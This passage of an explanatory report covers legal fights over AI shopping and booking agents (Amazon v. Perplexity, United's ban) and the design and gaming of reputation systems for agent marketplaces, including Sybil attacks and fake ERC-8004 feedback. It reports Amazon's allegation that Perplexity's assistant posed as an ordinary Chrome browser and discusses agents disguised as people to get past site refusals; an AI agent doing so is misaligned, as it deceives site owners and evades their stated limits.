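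Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026, a judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using the assistant on Amazon. The judge followed *Power Ventures*, an earlier case that Facebook had won. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that this case established that a platform may revoke a company's access even if users have shared their passwords with that company.

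On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's finding that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges concluded that the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon, using their own computers. They also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for using agents. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

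The judges accepted that the agent is the customer's tool, but not that it may therefore do whatever the customer may do. They decided who had accessed Amazon for the purposes of two laws, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable under others. In a footnote, they wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The customer may therefore be the one who breaks those terms. HaystackID cites Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, who wrote that the risk passes from the toolmaker to the person who sent the tool.

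Eric Goldman, a law professor who published McCarthy's article on his blog, warns that if websites set up more contractual barriers, people could get into legal trouble simply by failing to check whether they may visit a site. But he also asks why the law should not support Amazon's wishes, which the company had made very clear. He notes that owners need the power to exclude hostile visitors but will claim more of it than they should. This means a seller could accuse the clinic of breach of contract even if nobody has broken a law against hacking.

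Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, an AI agent from Meta, and told users that unauthorised agents violated conditions the users had accepted. The next day, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that at a hearing in November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable. On 1 December, a federal judge in California narrowed the suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, as Eslinger reported in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*.

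Amazon justifies blocking Muse by comparing such agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits in one respect, since Meta offers Muse's shopping service to many people and could gain influence over where they buy. But each order comes from a customer who already has an Amazon account and has chosen to shop there, so using Muse is more like sending an assistant to a shop.

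Amazon also objects that Muse appears to store customers' login details and bypasses the personalised recommendations on its pages. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods because they go into secure storage. If true, this weakens the complaint about security but not the one about recommendations. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* reports that Perplexity had accused Amazon of wanting to keep agents out because they "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising. Other shops see an advantage in agents, including Walmart, which has partnered with Meta on Muse.

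### United and Delta

Airlines are divided too. On 11 November 2026, United announced a ban on unauthorised personal agents. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, an agent needs the airline's written permission to use its website or app, even if the customer has shared a password and is supervising. The ban also covers bookings through travel agencies. United says it will cancel without notice any new bookings by unauthorised agents, but will honour those made before the announcement.

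United exempts ordinary browsers, search indexing and accessibility tools such as screen readers from its ban. The exemption is harder to apply when a customer who cannot use a keyboard or mouse relies on an agent to fill in the booking form, because the agent is then both an accessibility tool and the kind of program that United forbids.

United's stated reasons are mostly about security, and include exposed passwords, unintended purchases and the declaration about dangerous items at check-in. Traffic from agents is very unlikely to be the motive, since the airline has reportedly detected few bookings by them. Revenue probably matters more than security. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, said that he did not want to "create another middleman". Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking* (2026) reports a similar point from the president of JetBlue,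 a rival airline, who attributed part of the airlines' concern to the possibility that AI intermediaries will eventually ask for payment.

Delta lets agents book through customers' authenticated accounts and holds the customers responsible for supervising them, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Delta has thus decided that it can manage without a ban despite having much the same security problems, although its policy puts more of the risk on customers. The article describes a hypothetical customer, Sarah, whose household agent spends 120,000 of her air miles one night without her permission. Her husband may have asked about a flight, or somebody may have hijacked her account, and the airline cannot tell which. Under a policy like Delta's, Sarah might have to bear the loss. Giving the agent limited permission that the airline could check would protect her better than sharing a password,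 and she could still use an agent.

An owner's freedom to set rules for agents should also depend on competition. Travellers who dislike United's rule can fly with Delta where both serve the route. Customers of a marketplace with no close rival have less choice, so its owner should need a better reason to exclude their agents.

### Agents that pose as people

Amazon alleges that Perplexity agreed with it in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, then resumed it and made its assistant look like an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself either.

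Failing to announce a tool is not always deceptive. A blind customer has no duty to tell a shop about a screen reader, and an assistant inside a browser looks to a site like that browser unless its maker adds a label. The omission becomes deceptive when the maker knows that a site wants agents to identify themselves or stay away, and makes the agent look human to avoid doing either.

Deception of this kind weakens the customer's argument. The clinic may still read the page itself, but its agent gets in only because the seller has mistaken it for a person. Supporters of agents could reply that agents hide because honest ones get blocked for no good reason. In saying so, they concede that the website's owner has refused entry, so the customer must show that the owner had no right to refuse. That may be possible for a few requests to a public page, but it is much harder for an account whose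 terms forbid agents.

The owner's argument about security is stronger when agents disguise themselves. A site that cannot recognise agents cannot set a separate speed limit for them, and it may charge advertisers for pages that no person saw. But a disguised agent is no reason to turn away agents that identify themselves. Owners may also respond with tests meant to keep out programs, which can shut out blind customers.

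The clinic loses little by being honest. Its agent can identify itself, make only a few requests and go to another seller if the first one refuses. If only that seller has the part, the purchasing manager can order it by hand.

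## How reputation is computed

If the clinic has bought from a seller before, its agent can consult the clinic's own records. Otherwise, it has to rely on other buyers' reports, which together form the seller's reputation. Agents share this record, but each decides for itself how far to trust the seller. For example, two clinics might read the same good record, and one might buy while the other refuses because it can get a guaranteed part elsewhere.

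### Lasting names and later customers

A record is useful only if it stays attached to the right agent. Buhler and Huhns (2001) argue in *Trust and Persistence* that reputation requires lasting agents with unique identities, because an agent that exists for a single task has no time to earn a reputation. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that without lasting identities, a seller could deliver poor goods, leave as soon as it is paid and rejoin under another name.

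Buhler and Huhns expect agents that search for information to earn a reputation by searching well, but they expect agents in commerce to inherit their owners' reputations, including their credit ratings. The clinic's agent should therefore look up the firm behind a seller's agent, because the firm may have traded for years even if its agent is new.

A shared record also makes a single sale more like one in a series, because later buyers can see how the seller treated this clinic. With the earlier figures, honesty is more profitable if cheating would lose the seller more than two later orders. If only a tenth of buyers read the record, the seller must expect more than twenty later orders for honesty to be more profitable.

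The seller can usually read the record too. *Decentralized Reputation Management for Cooperating Software Agents in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Fischer, Grünert and colleagues, 2006) describes this as an incentive, since agents can compare their own ratings with those of others. In its design, ratings also remain after the agents that gave them have left.

### The beta formula

The simplest way to combine reports is to add them up. The auction site eBay counted a good rating as +1, a neutral one as 0 and a bad one as −1, and added up the ratings from the last six months. Under this rule, a seller with 100 good ratings and 40 bad ones would score 60, while a seller with 50 good ratings and no bad ones would score 50.

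Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, instead estimate the chance that the next sale will go well:

score = (good + 1) ÷ (good + bad + 2)

The formula treats the seller's true share of good sales as unknown and initially assumes that every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each report makes some shares more likely and others less so. The resulting probabilities follow a beta distribution, and the score is its mean. This score is the same as if every seller had started with one good and one bad sale.

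A seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales scores 9/12, or 0.75. This is above the clinic's threshold of 0.6, so the agent can buy from it. A newcomer with no record scores 1/2, or 0.5, so the agent refuses it.

In Jøsang and Ismail's example, 7 good outcomes and 1 bad one give 0.8. This is the average, although they call it the most likely value. The most likely value is 0.875, where the curve peaks. The average is the right figure for the clinic because its threshold is based on average gains and losses.

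A single good sale would raise the newcomer's score to 2/3, which is above the threshold. An established seller with 200 good and 100 bad sales has almost the same score, but on far stronger evidence. If every share of good sales was equally likely at the start, there is a 36% chance that the newcomer's true share is below 0.6, compared with about 1% for the established seller. A clinic that cares only about its average result on one purchase can treat the two alike, but one about to sign a contract for regular deliveries should take the difference in evidence into account.

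A buyer can report a sale as partly good and partly bad, such as half and half when a part works but arrives late. Jøsang and Ismail also suggest giving more weight to expensive sales. Suppose the seller's 8 good sales were 10-euro cables and its 2 bad ones were 300-euro pump parts. If each sale is weighted by its price, with 100 euros as one unit, the seller has 0.8 good units and 6 bad ones, and its score drops from 0.75 to 0.20.

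### Giving recent reports more weight

The basic formula reacts slowly when a seller with a long record gets worse. After 200 good sales, a seller could send 133 bad parts in a row before its score fell to 0.6.

Jøsang and Ismail therefore add a forgetting factor between 0 and 1. Each time a report arrives, the system multiplies the existing totals by the factor and then adds the new report. With a factor of 0.8, the latest report counts fully, the one before it counts 0.8, the one before that 0.64, and so on. The order of the reports now matters:

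| Ten reports, oldest first | No forgetting | Factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bad, then 8 good | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 8 good, then 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.57 |

The clinic's agent would buy from the first seller and refuse the second. The seller with 200 good sales would now fall to 0.6 after only two bad parts.

However, a system that forgets quickly never has enough evidence to give any seller a very high score. Even a perfect seller cannot score above 0.86 with a factor of 0.8, or above 0.81 with a factor of 0.7. A clinic that can buy a guaranteed part for 380 euros needs sellers without a guarantee to score above 0.84, so with a factor of 0.7 it would refuse them all. Forgetting also hurts honest sellers, who could lose most of their customers after two unlucky defects in a row.

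### EigenTrust and the standing of reporters

So far, a report from an unknown buyer counts as much as one from a respected hospital. Jøsang and Ismail's formula discounts each report according to the reporter's own record. A good report counts as half a report if the reporter has received three good reports and no bad ones, and as about 0.29 of a report if the reporter has also received three bad ones. A report from someone with no record has no effect.

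The reporters' own reliability must also be judged, so EigenTrust calculates all members' reputations together. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, where members were passing round fake and damaged files. For each other member, a member subtracts the number of bad dealings from the number of good ones and sets negative results to zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that its ratings add up to one however many dealings it claims to have had.

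Suppose three agents, A, B and C, trade spare parts. A gives three quarters of its vote to B and a quarter to C. B splits its vote equally between A and C, and C gives its whole vote to A. Each agent starts with a standing of one third. In each round, every agent's new standing is the sum of the votes it receives, each multiplied by the voter's current standing.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
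| Start | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After one round | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After two rounds | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Final result | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

In the second round, B rises from 0.25 to 0.38 although nobody has changed their vote, because A, its only supporter, now has higher standing. The changes get smaller until the numbers settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 members, this took fewer than ten rounds.

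The method also needs some pre-trusted members, such as the network's designers or its earliest users. They receive a fixed share of all standing in every round, regardless of the votes. If a member has nobody to vote for, the method treats it as voting for the pre-trusted members.

Suppose B and C vote only for each other, while A has received useless parts from both and votes for neither. If A is pre-trusted and the fixed share is a tenth, B and C lose a tenth of their combined standing every round until they have almost none. Without pre-trusted members, A's unused vote might be divided equally among all three, and B and C would end up with all the standing. The same would happen if B were pre-trusted instead of A. Kamvar and colleagues accept that the choice of pre-trusted members is critical, so EigenTrust still depends on somebody's judgement about whom to trust first.

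Unlike the beta formula's scores, its scores add up to 1 across the whole network, so in a market with a thousand sellers the average score is 0.001. The clinic could use them to rank its three sellers but could not compare them with its threshold of 0.6, and the top-ranked seller may still be bad. Because the method sets negative results to zero, a buyer gives a member that cheated it the same score as one it has never met.

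Newcomers start with a standing of zero. If everyone always chose the member with the highest standing, that member would attract more and more requests, like the top seller in Rasmusson and Janson's market. Kamvar and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 20 honest members. They therefore let members choose at random, with better odds for those of higher standing and a 10% chance of choosing someone whose standing was zero. The busiest member then handled about 8% of requests.

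Another simulation added dishonest members who always sent fake files and did not know one another at the start. Even when they made up 70% of the network, only around 10% of downloads were fake. Many of those fakes came from honest members, who were set to send a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

EigenTrust assumes that members who provide good files also rate other members honestly. This is plausible for people who want the network to work, but less so for competing sellers, who may deliver good products and still lie about their rivals.

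### FIRE and its four sources

A buyer often has other evidence besides a pooled score. FIRE, a model that Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, proposed, combines four sources:

- Own experience: how the seller treated this buyer in the past.
- Role: what the buyer expects of sellers of this type, such as authorised dealers.
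- Witnesses: reports that the buyer collects from other buyers.
- References: signed reports from earlier customers that the seller carries and shows on request.

To find witnesses who have dealt with a seller, an agent asks two acquaintances. If they have not dealt with the seller, each names two others who might have, and the search continues through a chain of up to five referrals. References supplied by the seller are much quicker to obtain, and a digital signature prevents the seller from changing them. But the seller can still leave references out, so one with 8 good sales and 2 bad ones will show only the good ones.

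Ratings run from −1 to +1. FIRE averages them, weighting each source by its importance multiplied by its reliability. A source's reliability rises with the number of ratings it has and how closely they agree. The importance figures below are FIRE's defaults, and the other numbers are invented for one of the clinic's sellers.

| Source | Rating | Importance | Reliability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
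| Own experience | none | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Role | −0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Witnesses | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| References | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The weighted average is 0.77/1.7, or about 0.45. Without the references, it would be about 0.27. Both figures are expected ratings, not probabilities, so the clinic would need a separate rule for how good a rating must be before it buys.

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 sellers of one service: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 unpredictable. Each group of 500 buyers used a different method to choose among them. Each purchase gave the buyer between −10 and 10 points, and service got worse with distance, so two buyers could have different experiences of the same seller.

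Buyers using FIRE gained about 2 points more per purchase than those using SPORAS, an earlier system that pools all ratings in one central score. By the tenth purchase, the averages were 5.53 for FIRE and 3.62 for SPORAS. After ten rounds, FIRE also used fewer ratings per assessment, about 3 on average compared with about 16 for SPORAS. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference in gains to SPORAS mixing reports from near and distant buyers, whereas FIRE gives most weight to the buyer's own experience.

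References helped from the first purchase, on which buyers who used them as well as their own experience and witnesses gained an average of 0.71 points, while those without references lost 0.50. The gap was widest on the fifth purchase, when buyers with references gained 5.02 points and those without gained 0.40. On the tenth, the gains were 5.89 and 2.57. This is encouraging for the clinic, which buys so rarely that it has no experience of its own.

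But every agent in the simulation reported honestly, which Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for an open system. The test therefore shows how much truthful customer references help. References might help buyers much less if sellers could write their own.

### Starting and spreading a reputation

All these methods have trouble with newcomers, because a new seller needs customers to build a record but can't get them without one. Deposits, gossip and paid anonymous reviewers can help start and spread a reputation.

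A deposit can solve the problem after a single sale. With a refundable deposit of 150 euros, the clinic needs only a 0.43 chance of a sound part, so it can accept a newcomer with a score of 0.5. If the part is sound, the score rises to 0.67 and the newcomer can trade without a deposit. If the part is bad, the score falls to 0.33 and the clinic would refuse the newcomer even with the same deposit.

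In gossip, agents pass on what they have experienced or heard. This needs no central record keeper, but an agent can hear about the same event several times. Suppose the seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales sends one more bad part. Its score should fall from 0.75 to 0.69. If the clinic's agent hears about that part from three acquaintances and counts three bad sales, the score falls to 0.60 and the seller loses the order. Jøsang and Ismail's method requires independent reports for this reason. Agents could meet this requirement by attaching a signed sale number to each report and ignoring repeats.

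Paid reviewers buy from sellers as ordinary customers would and publish the results. They have to be anonymous, because a seller that recognised one could send its best part. Jøsang and Ismail single out one such service, eRatings, because most other rating sites did little for merchants without a record. Staff of Consumer Reports Online made test purchases for eRatings. A test purchase of the pump part costs 300 euros, too much for one clinic but only 3 euros each if a hundred share it. The clinics would still have to agree to do so, and each would prefer that the others paid.

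Buyers could also earn money from the reports they already have. Huynh and colleagues describe a proposal by Jurca and Faltings in which brokers buy reports and sell the combined results. The payments are designed so that agents who report incorrectly gradually lose money.

Buhler and Huhns suggest a fourth route, modelled on open-source programmers, who gain standing from what they give away. A hostile agent would have to serve the community before it could harm it, and that service might be worth more than the damage. This depends on how much service the community demands. Under the beta formula, a seller passes the clinic's threshold after one honest sale, and it could recover the effort of that sale by selling its first useless part.

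### ERC-8004

Developers working on Ethereum, a blockchain (a record that many computers maintain jointly), have combined several of these ideas in ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents. Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents* describes three registries in the standard. The identity registry gives each agent a digital token as a lasting identifier. The reputation registry holds structured feedback from clients. The validation registry lets agents request independent checks of their work.

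Developers can choose how to establish trust. They can rely on clients' feedback or have others rerun a task, with money at stake to discourage careless or false checks. They can also use a cryptographic proof about a model's computation or an attestation from protected hardware. The standard does not handle payments or prices. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote it, and its website describes a community effort with more than 50 contributing organisations.

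ERC-8004 resembles FIRE most closely in the evidence it gathers. Its client feedback corresponds to FIRE's witness reports, and its independent checks are similar to those of paid reviewers. FIRE specifies how to combine its sources into one rating, whereas ERC-8004 lets developers choose a method, such as applying the beta formula to the feedback. ERC-8004's shared storage is closer to Fischer and colleagues' design, in which many computers jointly maintain what users can treat as a single record.

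The validation registry suits digital work best, because another agent can repeat a calculation or check a translation but cannot repeat the delivery of a pump part. For this purchase, the clinic would rely mainly on feedback. ERC-8004 would give its agent a common place to find that feedback but would not make it more accurate. A lasting identifier helps an honest seller keep its record, but it does not by itself stop a dishonest seller from getting a second identifier.

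### What one number hides

Suppose a seller has 90 good reports for bandages, and 2 good and 8 bad ones for pump parts. Its overall score is 0.91, but its score for pump parts alone is 0.25. Separate scores for each product would show the clinic this difference, but would leave many sellers with few or no reports for a given product, and so with scores near 0.5. Fischer and colleagues propose a compromise, in which an agent also considers a seller's conduct in related roles. When the clinic buys a pump part, reports about valves might then carry some weight, and reports about bandages very little.

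Buyers of the same product want different things. Huynh and colleagues give the example of two news services, one always accurate but sometimes late, the other fast but less reliable. A reader cannot tell from an average rating which service would suit them better, so FIRE can keep separate ratings for qualities such as speed and accuracy. A clinic whose only pump has failed could then give more weight to fast delivery, while a clinic with a spare could give more weight to sound parts.

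A score may also hide unreported dissatisfaction. Yu and Singh's *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites research by Resnick and colleagues, which found that eBay ratings were almost always positive and buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were closely correlated. If nearly every seller scores close to 1, a buyer learns little from comparing scores.

Finally, the seller behind a name can change. A fraudster might buy an honest firm along with its good record, or the firm might replace the language model that runs its agent. Huynh and colleagues tested something similar by giving each seller a 2% chance per round of switching to a different type, for example from good to bad. FIRE's buyers still made clear gains on average, while SPORAS did worse than in the other tests of changing conditions. But these buyers made a purchase at least every four rounds on average,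 so they soon noticed a change. A clinic that buys once in several years would have to learn about the change from others.

A marketplace could require sellers to announce such changes and then count their old reports at, for example, a tenth of their value. A seller with 50 good sales would then start at 0.86 instead of 0.98, and three bad parts would bring it down to 0.6, compared with 33 if its old reports kept their full value. The seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales would drop to 0.6 immediately and lose the clinic's order, so it would have a good reason not to announce its new model.

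## How reputation systems are gamed

Failing to disclose a new language model is only one way to exploit a reputation system. A dishonest seller can break any of the assumptions used to calculate reputation: that sellers keep their names, that each party reports under only one name, that reports are true, and that sellers will behave as they have in the past.

### Dropping a bad name

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Under the beta formula, it improves the score of any seller with more bad reports than good ones. For example, a seller with 2 good and 8 bad reports has a score of 0.25, while a newcomer starts at 0.5. If registration is free, the seller can double its score by registering again. EigenTrust avoids this by giving newcomers no standing, but this also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

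In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked whether a community could protect itself without treating newcomers badly. In their model, a large group of players pairs off at random each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 1 point each, and two who cheat get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, newcomers permanently replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but players can change names freely, and nobody can tell a renamed player from a real newcomer.

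If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had misbehaved in the previous round, and newcomers would do as well as anyone else. If new names are free, a cheat can collect 2 points and come back as a newcomer. To deter this, the players could threaten to stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This works in theory, but a single malicious player or a typing mistake would end all cooperation.

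A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues" by requiring them to cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. Because cheating earns 1 point more than cooperating, a player who starts again under a new name must lose at least 1 point on average. If a tenth of the players leave each round and mistakes are rare, established players must cheat newcomers in about 58% of their meetings. A player who stays for the average of ten rounds then earns about 9.5 points, compared with 10 if everyone always cooperated. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do much better.

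In return for this loss of half a point, established players can cooperate with one another without anyone having to reveal who they are. Friedman and Resnick point out that online support groups for people with AIDS could not function without some anonymity. But the loss is an average, and it falls unfairly on sellers that don't stay long. A seller that only wants to sell a single spare part may never earn back its dues, while one that stays for years will barely notice them.

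In practice, traders already impose dues on newcomers. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers to an online market for playing cards had to send their card first and hope the other trader would do the same. The clinic's agent also imposes dues when it refuses to buy from a newcomer without a deposit.

### Many names for one party

The seller could also keep its name and invent some customers. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to outvote or outrank honest participants. If the seller with 2 good and 8 bad sales adds twenty invented good reports, its score rises from 0.25 to 23/32, or about 0.72. Eleven would have been enough to pass the clinic's threshold of 0.6. Attacking a rival takes even fewer false reports, since four complaints would lower the score of a seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales from 0.75 to 0.56.

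Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that, under realistic conditions, a large open network can stop one attacker from posing as many participants only if a central authority certifies identities. Without such an authority, participants could require each identity to complete a calculation that keeps an ordinary computer busy, but an attacker whose computer is ten times as powerful could still pass as ten participants. If the tests take place at different times, even an attacker with an ordinary computer could pass them one after another under any number of names. Participants could instead ask identities they have already accepted to vouch for new ones, but an attacker with enough accepted identities could use them to vouch for more.

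The tests would therefore work only if everyone had similar computing power and took them at the same time. This is hardly possible on a network that includes both phones and data centres.

A central authority does not automatically solve the problem either. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur gives no way to ensure that each party receives only one identity. In practice, someone has to check identities by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow in a large system. The authority also has to find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

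Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation formula can resist the sybil attack. Traupman, restating the result, calls a formula symmetric if relabelling the members does not change their reputations. This means that only the pattern of ratings matters.

Symmetry is a weakness because an attacker can create a fake twin of every member and have the twins rate one another exactly as the real members do. The twin of the most respected seller then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so a symmetric formula must give both the same score. The basic beta formula is symmetric because it counts every report equally, whoever wrote it.

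An asymmetric formula starts from particular members, such as the buyer. Suppose the clinic accepts up to 5 units of recommendation from a hospital it knows, and the hospital gives a seller 2 units. From the clinic's point of view, the seller receives at most 2 units. Twenty fake buyers could each give the seller 100 units without changing this total, because nobody the clinic trusts has given the fake buyers any units.

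Cheng and Friedman gave conditions under which formulas based on such flows are safe from Sybil attacks. *AgentValve* (2026) applies a similar idea to payments between agents. However often fake identities recommend each other, the limit that honest agents have set for the group does not rise.

The disadvantage is that an honest seller unknown to the clinic's contacts gets a score of zero. Two clinics may also calculate different scores for the same seller, so the seller no longer has one public reputation. EigenTrust is asymmetric too, because of its pre-trusted members, but asymmetry alone does not make a formula safe.

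### False reports and silence

Real buyers who report only once may still have reasons to lie or say nothing. *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* (Jurca and Faltings, 2003) describes three. A report helps the reporting agent's competitors, so the agent does better to stay silent. Praising another agent slightly lowers one's own standing by comparison, and a false complaint raises it. The last two reasons apply mainly when agents rate their competitors, but the first also applies to buyers. If the clinic tells others about an excellent seller, the seller may have no parts left the next time the clinic needs one.

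Jurca and Faltings propose a scheme in which an agent buys information about a possible partner from a broker before a deal. If the deal goes ahead, the agent can then sell the broker a report on whether the partner cooperated or cheated. The broker pays only if this report matches the next one about the same partner.

If a seller sends a sound part with probability *p* each time, the chance that it behaves the same way twice in a row is

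*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

A buyer that always tells the truth has at least a 50% chance of being paid for each report. If the seller is honest 80% of the time, a truthful buyer gets paid for 68% of its reports, while one that always reports the opposite gets paid for 32%. The price of information equals the average payment for a report, so truthful buyers should at least break even.

This works only if most other agents already tell the truth, and Jurca and Faltings leave open how a community would reach that point. They also assume that agents make no other payments to each other. A seller that paid buyers for praise could undo the brokers' incentive.

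The scheme also gives a buyer that receives one of this seller's rare bad parts a reason to report it as good, although a truthful report would be the most useful one to other buyers. A buyer that always reported "good" would match the next truthful report 80% of the time, compared with 68% if it always told the truth. The broker could pay more for matching reports of an unusual result, but it would need to know how unusual the result was.

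Jurca and Faltings tested the scheme in a simulation with 10,000 trading agents and ten brokers. Cooperative agents became richer than cheats, and agents that used the information became richer than those that ignored it. When 1% of the agents lied, the liars ended up poorer than the truthful agents.

The researchers then increased the share of liars and worked out how this would distort reputations in the long run. Applied to two sellers when 30% of buyers lie, their formulas give these results:

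| How the liars report | Seller honest 80% of the time | Seller honest 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No liars | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| The opposite of what happened | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Always bad | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| At random | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The better seller still ranks first in every row, but the clinic would wrongly refuse it if the liars always reported bad sales. Liars who report the opposite of what happened do the most damage as their numbers grow. When they make up half of the buyers, every seller has a reputation of 0.5, and above half, the worst sellers rank highest.

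### Good conduct on small sales

A seller can also use an accurate record to cheat. It might sell cheap cables honestly until buyers trust it, then send a clinic a useless pump part.

If the clinic can get a guaranteed part elsewhere, it buys from other sellers only if they score above 0.84. A new seller needs five good sales to exceed that score. If it makes them by selling 10-euro cables at a loss of 2 euros each, the record costs it 10 euros. The seller can then make 300 euros from a useless part instead of 100 from a sound one. The bad report lowers its score to 0.75, so it can no longer sell to this clinic, but it can build a new record under a new name for another 10 euros.

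Cheating therefore pays when

```
extra profit from cheating
   is greater than the smaller of
      future profit from the old record
      cost of building a new record
```

In this example, the extra profit from cheating is 200 euros and a new record costs 10, so cheating pays even if the seller would otherwise have received fifty more orders. If the seller could not change its name, three expected orders would be enough to keep it honest. When new names are free, each new record has to cost more than 200 euros to deter cheating, which would take over a hundred of these cable sales.

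A seller can sometimes cheat without changing its name. One that cheats on every fourth sale keeps a long-run score of 0.75. If the fourth sale is always a pump part and the other three are cables, every clinic that buys a pump part gets a useless one. Giving recent reports more weight does not help much. With a forgetting factor of 0.8, the seller's score would eventually stay at or above 0.61, so clinics with a threshold of 0.6 would keep buying.

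Weighting each report by the price of the sale works better against this trick and would lower the seller's long-run score to 0.09. A new seller would also need 43 cable sales instead of five to get above 0.84, at a total loss of 86 euros. That loss would still be worthwhile for a seller planning to cheat on a 300-euro part, and honest cable sellers would take much longer to prove themselves.

*Reputation Management Systems for Peer-to-Peer Networks* uses the term "strategic oscillation" for alternating between good and bad conduct. It describes TrustGuard, a system that also considers members' earlier reputations, so that a short run of good behaviour counts for less.

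### Fake feedback in ERC-8004 registries

The agent registries based on the ERC-8004 standard give some idea of how common such attacks are. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all the feedback in the registries on three blockchains, from their launch in early 2026 until 13 May.

The registries prevent an agent's owner from rating it, but the owner can still do so from a new wallet (a blockchain account). Xiong and colleagues therefore traced who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. If the same wallet had funded several reviewers, directly or through other reviewers, they treated the group as suspect.

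| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Suspect reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Suspect feedback | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with only suspect feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A company might fund wallets for many real customers, so a shared source of money does not prove fraud, and the percentages are best read as shares of suspect feedback. But some groups of wallets are hard to explain as real customers. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets, and each gave ten agents a score of 100. All but one of the wallets then did nothing more. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 linked reviewers wrote 21,863 records, about three quarters of all the feedback there.

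Among agents that also had other feedback, the suspect feedback raised the median Ethereum agent's score by 11 points but lowered the median score on BNB Smart Chain by 9. Some of it may have come from automated programs filling the registries for other reasons. Xiong and colleagues did not study whether anyone lost money because of the suspect feedback.

Their other findings do not depend on how they grouped the reviewers. At least 98.7% of the records on each blockchain contained neither a payment reference nor a link to a task. The references that did exist were weak evidence because nobody checked them. Of the 770 records on Base with a claimed proof of payment, 92.6% came from suspect reviewers, the same share as among records with no evidence.

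The registry's built-in summary is also easy to manipulate because it is a plain average of ratings that can be almost any number. The agent with the most feedback had 1,552 records averaging 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would have lowered its average to zero. A median would prevent this because an attacker would need to control about half the ratings to move it at will.

At these prices, the eleven reports that would get the seller with 2 good and 8 bad sales past the clinic's threshold would cost about 60 cents on Ethereum or 3 cents on Base, plus the small cost of setting up the wallets. The median agent on Base whose income Xiong and colleagues could trace had received only 70 cents. A market with so little money may not show how people would behave in one for medical equipment, where cheating would be more profitable but sellers might also have more to lose.

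The registries have since grown. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 registered agents and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains on 3 August. They treat feedback as evidence that people use the reputation system, but that inference is doubtful if most of the feedback comes from a few coordinated groups. Their total for BNB Smart Chain, 11,705 records, is less than half the number Xiong and colleagues found there in May. The registry never deletes records, so the two studies must have counted differently.

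### What the defences cost

| Attack | Most direct defence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whitewashing | Entry fee for each new name | Keeps out small and poor sellers |
| Sybil attack | Verified identity, one per party | Expensive checks and less privacy |
| Invented reports | Reports tied to real payments | A record of who bought what |
| Cheating after small sales | Deposit that rises with the price | Ties up honest sellers' money |

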